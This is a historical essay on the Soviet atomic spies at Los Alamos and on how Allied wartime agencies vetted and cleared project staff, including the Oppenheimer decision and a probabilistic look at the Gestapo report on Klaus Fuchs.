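# Atomic spies at Los Alamos and security clearance under wartime urgency

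## The bomb projects, the spies and the agencies that vetted them

The atomic spies were a few people who worked on the American, British and Canadian atomic bomb projects during the Second World War and secretly passed what they learned to the Soviet Union. Historians know of four at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the United States designed and built the first bombs: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, and two soldiers with technical jobs, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Each held a clearance, meaning that officials had decided he could have access to secret information, so the history of the leak is largely about how wartime governments decided whom to trust.

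### Two projects and a feared German bomb

Britain started first. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham University, calculated that a moderate amount of uranium-235, the scarce form of uranium that splits most readily, would make an extremely powerful explosive. As refugees from enemy territory they lacked clearance for the university's secret radar work, which left them free to think about uranium. They feared that German scientists were already working on the same weapon, and they saw no defence against it except the threat to retaliate with one. A committee of senior scientists reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and by September Winston Churchill and the chiefs of staff had accepted its recommendation. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* notes that this made Britain the first state to decide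 to acquire an atomic bomb. A year later the project, code-named Tube Alloys, had stalled because wartime Britain had neither the steel nor the skilled workers for even a pilot plant to separate uranium.

Refugees also raised the alarm in the United States. According to a Department of Energy history, the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues thought it their duty to warn Americans that Germany might build an atomic bomb first. Albert Einstein passed the warning to President Roosevelt in a 1939 letter. Roosevelt set up a small committee, but the large effort began only in 1942, when the US Army took over the work. The Army ran it through the new Manhattan Engineer District under General Leslie Groves, which gave the Manhattan Project its name. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium-235, and reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, the other bomb material. From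 early 1943, Los Alamos worked on the weapons themselves under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

The scientists who gathered there believed they were in a "desperate race with Germany", as Jones puts it in *Manhattan* (1985), the Army's official history. Germany was in fact far behind, but nobody in Washington or London could be sure of that. As late as early 1944, Allied intelligence indicated that the Germans might have reached an advanced stage. The belief in a close race was mistaken but reasonable, and it hurried every clearance decision of these years.

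For two years the British and American projects ran side by side without merging. In 1941 the British, who thought themselves ahead, showed little interest when Roosevelt proposed a joint project; by the time they wanted one, the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists in. Churchill and Roosevelt settled the matter at Quebec on 19 August 1943. The preamble to the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) gives speed as the reason for pooling "all available British and American brains and resources". Under its terms:

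- neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent;
- neither would pass information about the project to third parties except by mutual consent;
- the US President would set the terms on which Britain shared in any post-war commercial benefits;
- a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work;
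- scientists of the two countries who worked on the same part of the research would exchange information fully, while exchange about the large production plants would depend on separate arrangements that the committee had to approve.

The "third parties" included the Soviet Union, by then an ally of both signatories. Secrecy towards Moscow was therefore agreed policy, whatever some scientists felt about it. The agreement contains nothing on clearance. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw atomic matters after the war, states that the two governments left the methods to the agencies that ran the work. From late 1943 Britain sent over a group of scientists, the British Mission, and the Army accepted Britain's assurance that they were trustworthy.

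### A changing Soviet Union and a left-wing emigration

What being a communist meant to a security officer changed twice in these years. In August 1939 the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with Germany, and within weeks the two had divided Poland. A communist in Britain then owed political loyalty to the partner of Britain's enemy. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 made the same person a supporter of Britain's most important fighting ally. After 1945 the alliance fell apart, and by 1947 the United States had declared a policy of toughness towards Moscow.

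The wartime alliance with the Soviet Union influenced which spies the Army looked for. The Army tried to keep Soviet agents out of the project, but the Joint Committee's staff found that much of the effort went into keeping out German, Italian and Japanese agents, who never appeared. The most serious espionage came from the Soviet Union, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history. The alliance made this espionage easier because the Soviet Union kept a large staff of diplomats and supply officials in the United States, some of whom were intelligence officers. Even when investigating a Soviet agent, the Army and the FBI were wary of upsetting an ally, according to the historians Klehr and Haynes in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*.

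Many of the refugee scientists stood on the left, mostly because of who had to flee. Hitler's government drove people out of German universities for Jewish descent and for their politics. *A Matter of Intelligence* (Brinson and Dove, 2014) counts communists, socialists, pacifists and liberals among the political victims, so a scientist who had left Germany for political reasons was almost bound to have a record that a conservative official would dislike. Communists were the first group the Nazis hunted. They were also the largest group among the political exiles in Britain, though *German Left-Wing Exiles to the UK*, an online history, puts the number of German communists admitted by 1939 at only about 200. Communism also attracted young opponents of the Nazis in the early 1930s, because the communists could look like the people who were actually fighting back. Left-wing views were therefore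 a poor way of telling one political refugee from another, and an officer who refused everyone who held them would have lost able and committed enemies of Hitler.

### The spies

Klaus Fuchs (1911–1988) joined the German Communist Party in 1932, fled to Britain the following year and earned doctorates at Bristol and Edinburgh. Peierls brought him into the British bomb work at Birmingham in 1941. Fuchs went to New York with the British Mission in December 1943 and to Los Alamos in August 1944, where he worked on implosion, which uses explosives to crush a plutonium core so that it detonates. After the war he headed theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research establishment, until his arrest in February 1950.

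Sources disagree about when Fuchs began to spy. *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*, the British National Archives' summary of his MI5 files, says he volunteered his services to the Russians in 1942. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes a Soviet intelligence file in which an officer wrote that Fuchs "has been our source since August 1941", and cites another that dates his first delivery of material to September of that year. The earlier date seems better supported, since it comes from the service that received the material and from a message written before his transfer to America. On either account, he was an established Soviet source before he crossed the Atlantic.

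Theodore Hall (1925–1999) was an American physics student at Harvard who arrived at Los Alamos in early 1944, aged 18. He was the youngest scientist on the project, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. Later that year he offered the project's secrets to Soviet agents in New York. He was never charged, and he admitted the spying only after the US government published the decoded Soviet cables that exposed him.

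David Greenglass, a machinist from New York, had joined the Young Communist League at 16. In the summer of 1944 the Army posted him to Los Alamos, where he made moulds for the explosive lenses that drive an implosion bomb. He passed sketches and descriptions of them to a Soviet courier. He testified that his sister Ethel Rosenberg and her husband Julius had helped recruit him.

Klehr and Haynes first publicly identified Oscar Seborer as a spy in 2019. An Army-trained electrical engineer, he reached Los Alamos by December 1944 and worked on the circuits that fire the bomb's detonators. Carr and McGehee (2021), in *The fourth atomic spy*, judge from the laboratory's records that he saw only a limited part of the project. He had already moved to the Soviet Union when an informant led the FBI to him in 1955.

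A fifth man, the British physicist Allan Nunn May, never worked at Los Alamos. He gave Soviet officers uranium samples and a written report while he was at the allied laboratory in Montreal. His arrest in 1946 was the first public sign that the project had leaked.

### Who did the vetting

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, advised ministries on whom to clear. A clearance rested on vetting, which meant inquiries into a person's past, associates and views. MI5 had more information on German refugees than on most people, because it had watched the political exiles since 1933 and kept files on them and their organisations. But the ministry that wanted the scientist made the decision, and it was short of physicists.

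In the United States the Army did both jobs. An agreement with the Navy and the FBI, revised in February 1942, made Army intelligence responsible for civilians who worked under military control. Over the next two years the Manhattan Engineer District built its own security force, with eleven branch offices from New York to Pasadena. Its officers checked backgrounds, followed suspects and placed undercover agents in laboratories and plants. By the project's own count, which the Federation of American Scientists published in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), they handled more than 1,500 cases of secret information reaching unauthorized people and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Carelessness or ignorance caused most of the leaks.

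The FBI hunted spies in the country at large. In early 1943 its agents helped discover that information from the Berkeley laboratory in California was reaching the Soviet consulate in San Francisco, and in 1944 they found a Soviet agent with contacts in the project's Chicago laboratory. But until 1947 the FBI was not responsible for investigating the people who worked on the bomb, and the Joint Committee's staff gave this as part of the reason the spies got in. It explains little about Fuchs's case, because no American agency vetted him.

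The FBI's main involvement came after the war, through Venona, the Army programme that decoded wartime Soviet intelligence cables. Codebreakers began the work in 1943 and eventually read nearly 3,000 messages, by the Nuclear Museum's count. The British government historians' *What's the Context?* (2020) describes how these messages led investigators to Fuchs. They did so years too late to be used to refuse him a post.

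In Oppenheimer's case, vetting informed the clearance decision but did not determine it. When Groves chose him in February 1943 to direct Los Alamos, Oppenheimer had only an interim clearance. His file held a good deal of adverse information, meaning anything on record that counts against clearance: he had given money to communist-supported causes, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law had all been communists. Army officers investigated, and one reported in June that Oppenheimer might still have a connection with the party. Groves read the findings and in July ordered the clearance anyway, "irrespective of the information which you have concerning Mr. Oppenheimer". He judged that the project's need for Oppenheimer outweighed the concerns in his file.

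The Army had no such file to weigh for members of the British Mission. It cleared them because Britain had already done so, and did not investigate them again.

### Timeline, 1933 to 1950

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1933 | Hitler takes power; Fuchs flees to Britain |
| August–September 1939 | Germany and the Soviet Union sign their pact; Britain goes to war with Germany |
| Spring–summer 1940 | Frisch and Peierls write their memorandum; Britain interns Fuchs as an enemy alien |
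| May–June 1941 | Peierls recruits Fuchs; Germany invades the Soviet Union, which becomes Britain's ally |
| August 1941 or 1942 | Fuchs begins to pass secrets (sources differ) |
| Summer 1942 | The US Army sets up the Manhattan Engineer District; Fuchs becomes a British subject |
| Early 1943 | Los Alamos opens |
| 19 August 1943 | Churchill and Roosevelt sign the Quebec Agreement |
| December 1943 | Fuchs starts work in New York with the British Mission |
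| 1944 | Hall (early in the year), Greenglass (summer), Fuchs (August) and Seborer (by December) reach Los Alamos |
| July–August 1945 | The United States tests the bomb, then drops two on Japan |
| Late 1945–early 1946 | A Soviet cipher clerk defects in Ottawa; British police arrest Nunn May |
| June 1946 | Fuchs leaves Los Alamos for Britain, and soon joins Harwell |
| 1947 | The FBI takes over investigation of US atomic staff |
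| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| February–March 1950 | British police arrest Fuchs; a court sentences him to 14 years |
| June 1950 | The FBI arrests Greenglass |

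## How the Manhattan Project cleared its own staff in a hurry

When the Army took over atomic research, it inherited the scientists already doing the work and whatever checks civilians had made on them. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the clearance rule dates to 1940, when the civilian committee in charge of uranium research adopted the armed services' regulations and had to obtain a clearance for every employee. The committee's successor, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), kept much the same system.

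Practice lagged behind the rule. In February 1942 James Conant, the president of Harvard and chairman of that committee, worried that the Berkeley laboratory was careless, and the Army lent him an intelligence officer named John Lansdale to check. Lansdale's draft memoir, *Military Service* (1987), describes the visit. He posed as a lawyer with some research to finish before he joined up. He walked through two open gates to the site of the new cyclotron, where the construction superintendent told him that the physicists were after a "new explosive". The blueprints lay on a bench, and he concluded that he could have stolen them. Scientists at the faculty club explained the separation of uranium isotopes to him. He later returned in uniform and read extracts from his diary to the staff.

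That September Groves asked Lansdale to take charge of security for the whole project. Lansdale's memoir is an inside account, but he wrote it more than forty years later and had his own record to defend. Wartime documents are more reliable where they contradict it.

### From application to clearance

Everyone at Los Alamos, soldier or civilian, needed a clearance and a pass, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. The checks made before granting them varied in thoroughness.

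Most people went through a routine check, which relied partly on a security questionnaire that applicants filled out themselves. Its value depended on the applicant's honesty, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's staff list a falsified questionnaire among the atomic programme's serious breaches. The check also relied on files, and Lansdale's officers asked the FBI whether it held anything on the people they were investigating. Because contractors hired much of the workforce themselves, the Manhattan Engineer District also examined their recruiting and sent inspectors to review clearance procedures at the sites.

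A smaller group received a second, more thorough investigation. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, this usually happened because the first check had turned up something worrying or too little information. The people investigated again were typically scientists and technicians who had recently arrived from abroad, especially from countries under Axis control. Lansdale's office also looked closely at the project's principal scientists because of the posts they held. A junior American with an unremarkable form fitted none of these categories, no matter how much secret information his job would give him access to.

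The fuller inquiries seem to have been uncommon. The project's own history, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, records just over 1,000 "general subversive investigations" for the entire war. That figure covers suspected disloyalty rather than clearance work as such, but it is small for a workforce of at least 100,000.

People often started work before their security checks were finished. The Joint Committee's staff wrote that the project had to employ tens of thousands of people quickly and could not wait for exhaustive procedures to be completed. Interim clearances solved this problem, but they gave access to the same secrets as full clearances, and anyone later refused full clearance would still know those secrets.

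Officers then had to interpret the findings, and many did so badly. Before he joined the project, Lansdale read the Army's investigation reports and found agents inferring disloyalty from rumour or from their superior's politics. One report labelled a major from Cincinnati a Nazi sympathiser because he had once belonged to a German-American Bund. The report reached General George Patton, who had the major locked in the brig of a troopship for a voyage to North Africa and back. Lansdale went to see Patton but could not dissuade him.

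Lansdale's own rule was narrower: he treated membership of the Communist Party, or clear sympathy with it, as a security risk, because he regarded the American party as in effect a branch of Soviet intelligence. Very liberal opinions, or membership of a front organisation (a body that communists ran or steered under another name), called only for further investigation. This distinction was sensible for a generation of scientists who had come of age in the 1930s, but applying it took more work than quickly refusing clearance.

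Field agents reported adverse findings to Lansdale's office in Washington, and a special board reviewed security cases at the Tennessee site. Groves, at the top of the chain, could order a clearance whatever the file contained. The district engineer, the colonel who ran the Manhattan Engineer District from day to day, would then issue it. Groves was open about his reasoning: "Speed of accomplishment was paramount." Because trained scientists were scarce, the project's leaders had from early on weighed the risk a person posed against what that person could contribute. Lansdale still refused people he strongly suspected of party membership or sympathy. The leading scientists often protested, and he remembered Oppenheimer as almost the only one who never did.

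### The FBI stands aside

In February 1943 FBI agents helped uncover the leak at Berkeley. In April Major General George Strong, the head of Army intelligence, met Edward Tamm, a senior aide to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover. They agreed that the FBI would investigate people connected with the atomic project only when Army intelligence specifically asked it to. The War Department took complete responsibility for clearances, and the arrangement lasted as long as the Manhattan Engineer District did.

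Secrecy probably explains the bargain better than rivalry does. Groves had picked Lansdale partly because Lansdale already knew about the bomb, which limited how many people had to be told. Involving another agency would have meant telling more. Before the Army took over, the FBI had nominally been responsible for atomic security, but nobody had told it that the project existed.

The loss of files was smaller than the agreement's wording suggests. Lansdale set up a direct channel to Tamm and to Lish Whitson, who ran what the FBI called its Communist Desk. Lansdale describes Whitson as a "gold mine of information". The FBI sent so many reports on Oppenheimer that Lansdale felt bombarded. The Army came closer to losing its own records, because a War Department economy measure would have ended its central files on individuals from January 1944. Groves moved Lansdale's unit into the Manhattan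 Engineer District partly to keep those files.

Under the agreement, FBI agents could still answer questions about a named person, but they could not decide on their own to ask about a new machinist or a young physicist in his old neighbourhood. A reply of "nothing on file" might mean that the person was harmless or that no one had ever opened a file. Finding out which required fieldwork by an Army force that was also chasing leaks, guarding against sabotage and supplying bodyguards. Lansdale remembered having several hundred officers and agents around the country by about 1943. The detachment that replaced this network began with 25 officers and 137 enlisted agents and later grew to 148 officers and 161 enlisted agents.

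The Joint Committee's staff thought the FBI would have done the clearance work better. They pointed to Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist in the Anglo-Canadian project who disappeared behind the Iron Curtain in 1950. He had lived in the United States in 1941 and 1942 and might have revealed his politics there, but the FBI had no duty to check. Lansdale thought little of the FBI as an organisation. He complained that its reports mixed hearsay, speculation and fact without sorting them, and that it seldom did surveillance well. Neither witness is neutral, and the Pontecorvo example is speculative. The safest conclusion is that the project gave up a second set of investigators who specialised in communists, at a time when it had too few investigators of its own.

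### Oppenheimer: a full file and a deliberate decision

In Oppenheimer's case, officials knew the risk they were taking. He had joined the bomb work in late 1941 on an interim clearance from OSRD, and in June 1942 he took charge of the small group studying how to build and detonate a weapon. By the time the Army finished examining him in the summer of 1943, he had been working on the most sensitive problem in the project for a year. Refusing him then would have deprived the project of its laboratory director, and he would still have known its secrets.

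Lansdale admits that he would ordinarily have refused a person with such a record without looking further, but he kept looking because of the post. The most useful evidence was a conversation that Army agents recorded by microphone in March 1943 between Steve Nelson, a Communist Party organiser on the West Coast, and Joseph Weinberg, a young Berkeley physicist who was agreeing to pass him information. The two men also said that Oppenheimer had once been very sympathetic to the party but had never joined, that he had changed a great deal, and that his wife was drawing him away from it, which Nelson regretted. Neither man knew that the Army was listening or had any reason to improve Oppenheimer's reputation with it, so their conversation is stronger evidence than character references.

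Accounts differ over how much the security officers objected. Lansdale remembered that Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, who led the investigation in California, strongly opposed clearing Oppenheimer. Pash's report of 29 June 1943, which the National Counterintelligence Center quotes, is milder. In it, Pash explained his suspicions and gave three options: replace Oppenheimer as soon as possible, train a deputy who could take over, or bring him to Washington and warn him that the government knew about his associations. Pash recommended the warning. He also wanted two counterintelligence agents assigned as bodyguards, officially to protect Oppenheimer from Axis agents but also to watch him.

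Lansdale supported clearing Oppenheimer. He interviewed him at length, talked several times with Oppenheimer's wife, Katherine, and concluded that Oppenheimer was loyal and would let nothing endanger the achievement that would make his name. Pash had reasoned similarly about Oppenheimer's ambition. Groves overrode the ordinary standard and the suspicions of the officer in the field, but he did so on the advice of his own chief of security, so the familiar story that he ignored his security men is only half right.

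Groves told the Secretary of War four years later that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared Oppenheimer. He was surely correct. An official responsible only for secrecy is blamed for a spy but not for a late bomb, so refusing clearance is always the safer choice. Groves was unusual in being responsible for both, which let him weigh one risk against the other but also gave him a motive to play down anything that threatened his schedule. Two things kept that motive in check. Lansdale recalled an energetic but unsuccessful search for another director. He also asked Groves what he would do if they became convinced that Oppenheimer was a spy, and Groves answered that he would "blow the project wide open".

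Within weeks of the decision, in late August 1943, Oppenheimer told Pash that a friend on the Berkeley faculty had acted as a go-between for Soviet representatives, but refused to name him. He named Haakon Chevalier only when Groves ordered him to. This was poor conduct in the head of a secret laboratory, though Oppenheimer had raised the matter himself, and the National Counterintelligence Center thinks it unlikely that Chevalier passed on any secrets. No evidence has emerged that Oppenheimer spied. This one good result does not prove that Groves's method was sound, since he might have been lucky. But Groves had current evidence about Oppenheimer, had tried to find a substitute, and kept Oppenheimer under watch afterwards. Few other clearances in the project received nearly as much thought.

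### Greenglass and Seborer: records that apparently stopped nobody

David Greenglass's communist ties were more clear-cut than Oppenheimer's, and he had a far weaker claim to an exception. The Joint Committee's staff found that he had belonged to the Young Communist League and associated extensively with communists until he entered the Army. Under Lansdale's rule, that history should at least have prompted a full investigation, and probably a refusal. Groves would hardly have intervened for a machinist in his early twenties.

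The Army even had somewhere else to put Greenglass, because Lansdale had persuaded the War Department to form special companies for soldiers whose loyalty it doubted, one for communist sympathisers and another for Nazi sympathisers. When investigators identified the Berkeley suspects, the Army drafted several of them and sent them to isolated posts instead of prosecuting them, because a trial would have exposed the secrets it was trying to protect. Greenglass reached the bomb project through military service, which was a recognised way to keep suspected communists out of it.

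It is uncertain whether any officer knew of his membership in 1944. The Joint Committee's staff attributed his access to general causes, chiefly the urgency of the work, and did not describe anyone weighing his past and deciding to overlook it. It seems more likely that nobody made the connection than that somebody made it and disregarded it.

Soviet intelligence's American agents chose Greenglass because he had communist connections, which should have kept him out of Los Alamos. He did not know he was working on parts for an atomic bomb until his wife told him, and she had heard it from the network that wanted to recruit him. His relatives knew about his communist connections, and so presumably did many people on the Lower East Side of New York, where he grew up. An investigator who spent a few days there would have had a fair chance of hearing about them too.

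Oscar Seborer's case is harder to judge. His family had communist ties, as Klehr and Haynes reported when they identified him, but a relative's politics are weaker evidence than a person's own. Groves had cleared Oppenheimer despite his closer communist ties. A fair officer who learned about the Seborers would have had reason to ask more questions before deciding whether to refuse clearance. There is no sign that anyone asked them, and whatever the Army found when it cleared him caused no lasting alarm.

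Haste explains much of this, because an army filling thousands of technical posts cannot interview every recruit's neighbours. But it does not explain why investigators looked more closely mainly at foreigners and famous people. Greenglass and Seborer were junior, American-born and in uniform. As far as the evidence shows, they passed through the part of the system where investigators looked least, into a laboratory where even junior staff could learn a great deal.

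### Where to send the investigators

According to the Joint Committee's staff, about 200,000 people took part in the American, British and Canadian projects, but only a few hundred of them could have given the Soviet Union sweeping information of vital significance. The staff concluded that security work was spread too widely to concentrate on those few hundred.

The figures in this example are assumptions chosen for illustration, except for the 200,000 and the three spies. A thin check, which is a search of existing files, takes an investigator one hour. A deep check takes 80 hours, including the file search and visits to former neighbours, teachers and employers. An investigator works 2,000 hours a year. There are 500 key staff, and three of them are spies, like Hall, Greenglass and Seborer, the three at Los Alamos whom the Army itself cleared. A thin check exposes a spy one time in five,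 and a deep check three times in five.

| Plan | Investigator-years | Spies found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Thin check of all 200,000 | 100 | 0.6 |
| Deep check of the 500 key staff only | 20 | 1.8 |
| Deep check of the 500, thin check of the rest | 120 | 1.8 |
| Deep check of all 200,000 | 8,000 | 1.8 |

The deep check of the few finds three times as many spies as the thin check of everyone, with a fifth of the effort, so it finds fifteen times as many per investigator-year. The thin check does badly because investigators spend 99.75 per cent of their hours on people who know little worth stealing. A deep check of everyone would have occupied the Army's detachment, at its later strength of 309, for about 26 years.

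The result does not depend much on the invented figures. Let $N$ be the whole workforce and $K$ the key staff, let $c_T$ and $c_D$ be the hours that a thin and a deep check take, and let $p_T$ and $p_D$ be their chances of exposing a spy. An hour spent on deep checks of the key staff finds more than an hour spent on thin checks of everyone whenever

$$\frac{c_D}{c_T} < \frac{p_D}{p_T} \times \frac{N}{K}.$$

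Here the right-hand side is 3 × 400, or 1,200, so a deep check could take 1,200 hours per person, more than half a working year, before the advantage disappeared.

The thin check, a search of files for German agents and possible saboteurs, was still worth an hour per person. The project's existence was secret, and any of the 200,000 might have alerted Germany to it, whether or not they understood the physics. The deep check guards against a different danger. Doing both takes 120 investigator-years, as the third row of the table shows, and the deep checks account for the smaller share. The full detachment could have done this work in less than five months if it had done nothing else, but it had many other duties and reached full strength only late in the project.

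Drawing up the list of 500 would have been harder than paying for it. Los Alamos already sorted people by importance, with one kind of badge for staff members, group leaders and other key personnel, and another for clerks, construction workers and less important technical staff. A list based on rank would probably have left out a soldier in a machine shop. Yet Greenglass became foreman of a shop that prepared weapon parts, and by his own testimony he picked up information far beyond his duties. The list would have had to depend on what each person could see and overhear, which changed from month to month as people moved between jobs. Because Los Alamos was so open internally, the practical answer may have been to list everyone who worked inside the technical area.

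The real cases suggest a success rate not far from the assumed three in five. A deep check would probably have exposed Greenglass's past and might have raised questions about Seborer. It could have done little about Hall, because there was nothing against him to find, and nothing about Fuchs, because the Army did not investigate him.

Deep checks would also have flagged many people who were not spies. If one in five of the key staff had some left-wing association, a plausible guess for scientists of that generation, the checks would have given Lansdale about 100 names, perhaps two of them spies. Refusing all 100 would have removed a fifth of the key staff, while clearing them all would have made the investigation pointless. Each person would have needed the kind of inquiry that Lansdale gave Oppenheimer, who would himself have been on the list. That inquiry took months of a senior officer's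 attention and used a hidden microphone.

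## Judging the German police report that Fuchs was a communist

The US Army had no information against Klaus Fuchs because it never investigated him, but Britain had some. In 1934 the German consul in Bristol told the city's chief constable that Fuchs, then a research student at the university, was a communist. The consul's information came from the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police. The chief constable passed the report to MI5, which kept it on file.

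The Gestapo was right that Fuchs was a communist. He had joined the German Communist Party after the Social Democrats expelled him, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Klaus Fuchs (1911–1988)*. The writer Rebecca West, quoted by the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, writes that in early 1933 he read on a train to Berlin that the Reichstag, the parliament building, had burned, took the hammer-and-sickle badge out of his coat and went into hiding. Harry Gold, his courier in America, testified that in 1945 Fuchs was worried because British troops had reached Kiel, his old university town, before the Russians and might find the "very complete dossier" that the Gestapo held on him there.

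According to the Joint Committee's staff, the British government knew by 1941, when Fuchs joined the bomb work, that Gestapo reports named him as a communist, but it could not check them. The staff also quote the journalist Kurt Singer, who wrote that the Home Office had Fuchs's party membership on record when it made him a British subject in 1942. MI5 officers reconsidered the allegation in several reviews between 1941 and 1944, and in 1950 the Prime Minister, Clement Attlee, had to account for it in Parliament.

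### Reasons to set it aside

Attlee told the Commons that the Gestapo in those years "accused everybody of being a Communist". He was exaggerating, but the Gestapo did have good reason to apply the label widely, because the Nazis justified their dictatorship as a defence against communism. Refugees were also witnesses against the regime. The Gestapo had nothing to lose by denouncing them to a foreign police force, and a denunciation might deprive a refugee of a residence permit or a job.

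An officer who knew Fuchs's family history could reasonably suppose that the Gestapo had given the son of a troublesome pastor its usual label of "communist". His father, Emil, was a well-known pastor and pacifist who spoke for a group of religious socialists and defied Hitler. The Nazis held Emil in a concentration camp for nine months and persecuted the rest of the family too.

Nobody in Britain could check the claim at its source. The people in Germany who knew the truth were the Gestapo and the communists, who were in camps or in hiding. Until war broke out in September 1939, Britain could have asked German officials, but the same police would have given the same answer, and the inquiry might have endangered the relatives Fuchs had left behind.

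If Britain had barred refugees from war work on the Gestapo's word, the Gestapo would also have learned that it could keep scientists from working for Britain by denouncing them, and it would have gained most by denouncing the ablest.

Even if the allegation was true, it did not obviously count against Fuchs. Few refugees had better reason than the communists to want Hitler beaten. West wrote that the tribunal that considered interning Fuchs in 1939 took his party membership as proof that he was anti-Nazi. Her account is unreliable on dates (she says he returned from internment in 1942, a year after he started work in Birmingham), so it is weak evidence of what the tribunal heard. But the reasoning she describes was sound for a body whose job was to find Nazi sympathisers.

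These arguments show that Britain should not have barred Fuchs on the report alone, but not that an officer should have ignored it. The Gestapo's hatred of communists gave it a motive to lie about who they were, but also a motive to find out, and no organisation had worked harder at finding out. The worry about rewarding denunciations applies only if a refugee loses his post because of one. If a denunciation only prompts an officer to make inquiries in Britain, the Gestapo gains very little by lying. An officer could have made such inquiries about Fuchs, because there were people in Britain to ask.

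### What his professors knew

Fuchs worked under the physicist Nevill Mott at Bristol and under Max Born, himself a refugee from Germany, at Edinburgh. Both men later wrote about his politics. Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, an online history by a researcher who suspects that British physicists shielded Fuchs, collects what they wrote. Its quotations from published memoirs are more useful than its theory about Rudolf Peierls, who recruited Fuchs, and its narrative needs to be read with care. It describes Peierls taking Fuchs to a meeting in Cambridge in June 1940, when by its own account Fuchs was already under arrest and about to sail for Canada.

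Mott wrote that Fuchs's views, "as we all knew, were very left wing", but added that many young physicists thought the same way in the years of Hitler's rise and the Spanish Civil War. In another memoir he called Fuchs a refugee "with communist sympathies". He could not remember discussing politics with Fuchs, but he did remember him at the Bristol branch of a society for cultural relations with the Soviet Union, which used to act out translated transcripts of Stalin's treason trials. Fuchs played the prosecutor, Vyshinsky, and accused the defendants with a "cold venom" that Mott would never have suspected in such a quiet man.

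Born wrote more bluntly that Fuchs "never concealed" that he was a communist. When the Soviet Union attacked Finland in the winter of 1939, Born recalled, everyone in the Edinburgh department sided with the Finns except Fuchs, who was passionately pro-Russian. This is the most telling of the recollections because Fuchs was backing Moscow while its pact with Germany was in force, an awkward position for an anti-Nazi.

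The two professors disagreed about why Fuchs left Bristol. Born wrote that Mott had sent him away for spreading communist propaganda among the undergraduates. Mott denied it and said that Bristol had more refugees than it could find permanent posts for. Mott may well be right, since he was describing his own decision. The dispute matters little here because, on either account, both men knew roughly what Fuchs's politics were.

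A more dramatic story deserves less weight. The biochemist Max Perutz wrote in 1987 that an old physicist friend had told him that the friend and Fuchs belonged to the same communist cell at Bristol. Perutz did not name the friend, and the claim reached print half a century after the event. It also conflicts with what the Attorney General, Hartley Shawcross, told the court at Fuchs's trial, that investigators had found no association between Fuchs and British members of the party, so either the friend was mistaken or the investigators missed a cell.

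Some people who knew Fuchs saw no sign that he was a communist. The physicist Hans Bethe, who worked at Bristol for a few months in 1934, remembered that most of the group there was far to the left but that Fuchs never joined its political discussions. Perutz thought that Peierls had no idea Fuchs was a communist. The Joint Committee's staff noted that Fuchs avoided talking about politics once he had secrets to protect, though not so completely that people noticed. The useful witnesses were those who had known him before 1941, because an officer who asked only his colleagues in Birmingham, or later in New York, would probably have heard that he was quiet and hard-working.

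Investigators could also have looked into Fuchs's internment. Britain arrested him as an enemy alien in the spring of 1940 and shipped him to a camp in Canada, where he taught Perutz theoretical physics and got to know Hans Kahle, a German communist who had commanded troops in the Spanish Civil War. Internees could not choose their company, and plenty of men who disliked communism must have talked to Kahle, so the acquaintance would have meant little by itself, but it would have meant rather more alongside the Gestapo's allegation and Born's account of the Finnish war.

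All of these men wrote after Fuchs's conviction, when people who had known him were searching their memories for signs. It is uncertain whether Born would have spoken as freely to an MI5 officer in 1941. He admired Fuchs and had pressed influential people to get him released. But he seems to have regarded Fuchs's communism as a sincere belief, and by the summer of 1941 the Soviet Union was an ally, so he had less reason to hide it then than at any time before or after.

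### Had Fuchs been a communist?

An officer with the Gestapo's report in front of him had two things to work out: whether Fuchs had been a communist, and whether a communist would spy. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, helps with both. Let $C$ be the claim that Fuchs had been a communist in Germany and $R$ the arrival of a Gestapo report that names him as one. Then

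$$\frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(\text{not } C \mid R)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(R \mid \text{not } C)}.$$

The officer multiplies his earlier odds that Fuchs was a communist by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the Gestapo is to denounce a real communist than someone else. Even a thoroughly biased source can be informative if it is more likely to accuse the guilty than the innocent.

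As an illustration, suppose that one political refugee in five had been a communist, and that the Gestapo, being very dishonest, denounced as communists 80 per cent of the communists who escaped abroad and 40 per cent of the other political refugees. A communist would then be only twice as likely to be denounced as another refugee, a likelihood ratio of 2. The police report would raise the odds that Fuchs had been a communist from 1:4 to 1:2, or from a 20 per cent chance to 33 per cent.

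Suppose the officer writes to Edinburgh. If Fuchs had been a communist, there is a 60 per cent chance that Born knows and admits it. If Fuchs had not been one, there is a 5 per cent chance that Born says he was anyway, perhaps because he confuses strong left-wing opinions with communism. So Born's confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 12.

| What the officer has | Chance that Fuchs had been a communist |
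|---|---|
| No evidence | 20% |
| The Gestapo report | 33% |
| The report, and Born confirms it | 86% |
| The report, and Born does not confirm it | 17% |
| Born's word alone, with the report thrown away | 75% |

Born's answer can raise or lower the estimate much more than the police report can. Even an officer who gave the Gestapo's word no weight would have reached 75 per cent by asking him. The calculation treats Born's knowledge as independent of the Gestapo's, which is fair because Born was describing what he had seen in Edinburgh. It would be wrong to multiply in Mott's answer as though it were also independent, because the two professors had discussed Fuchs.

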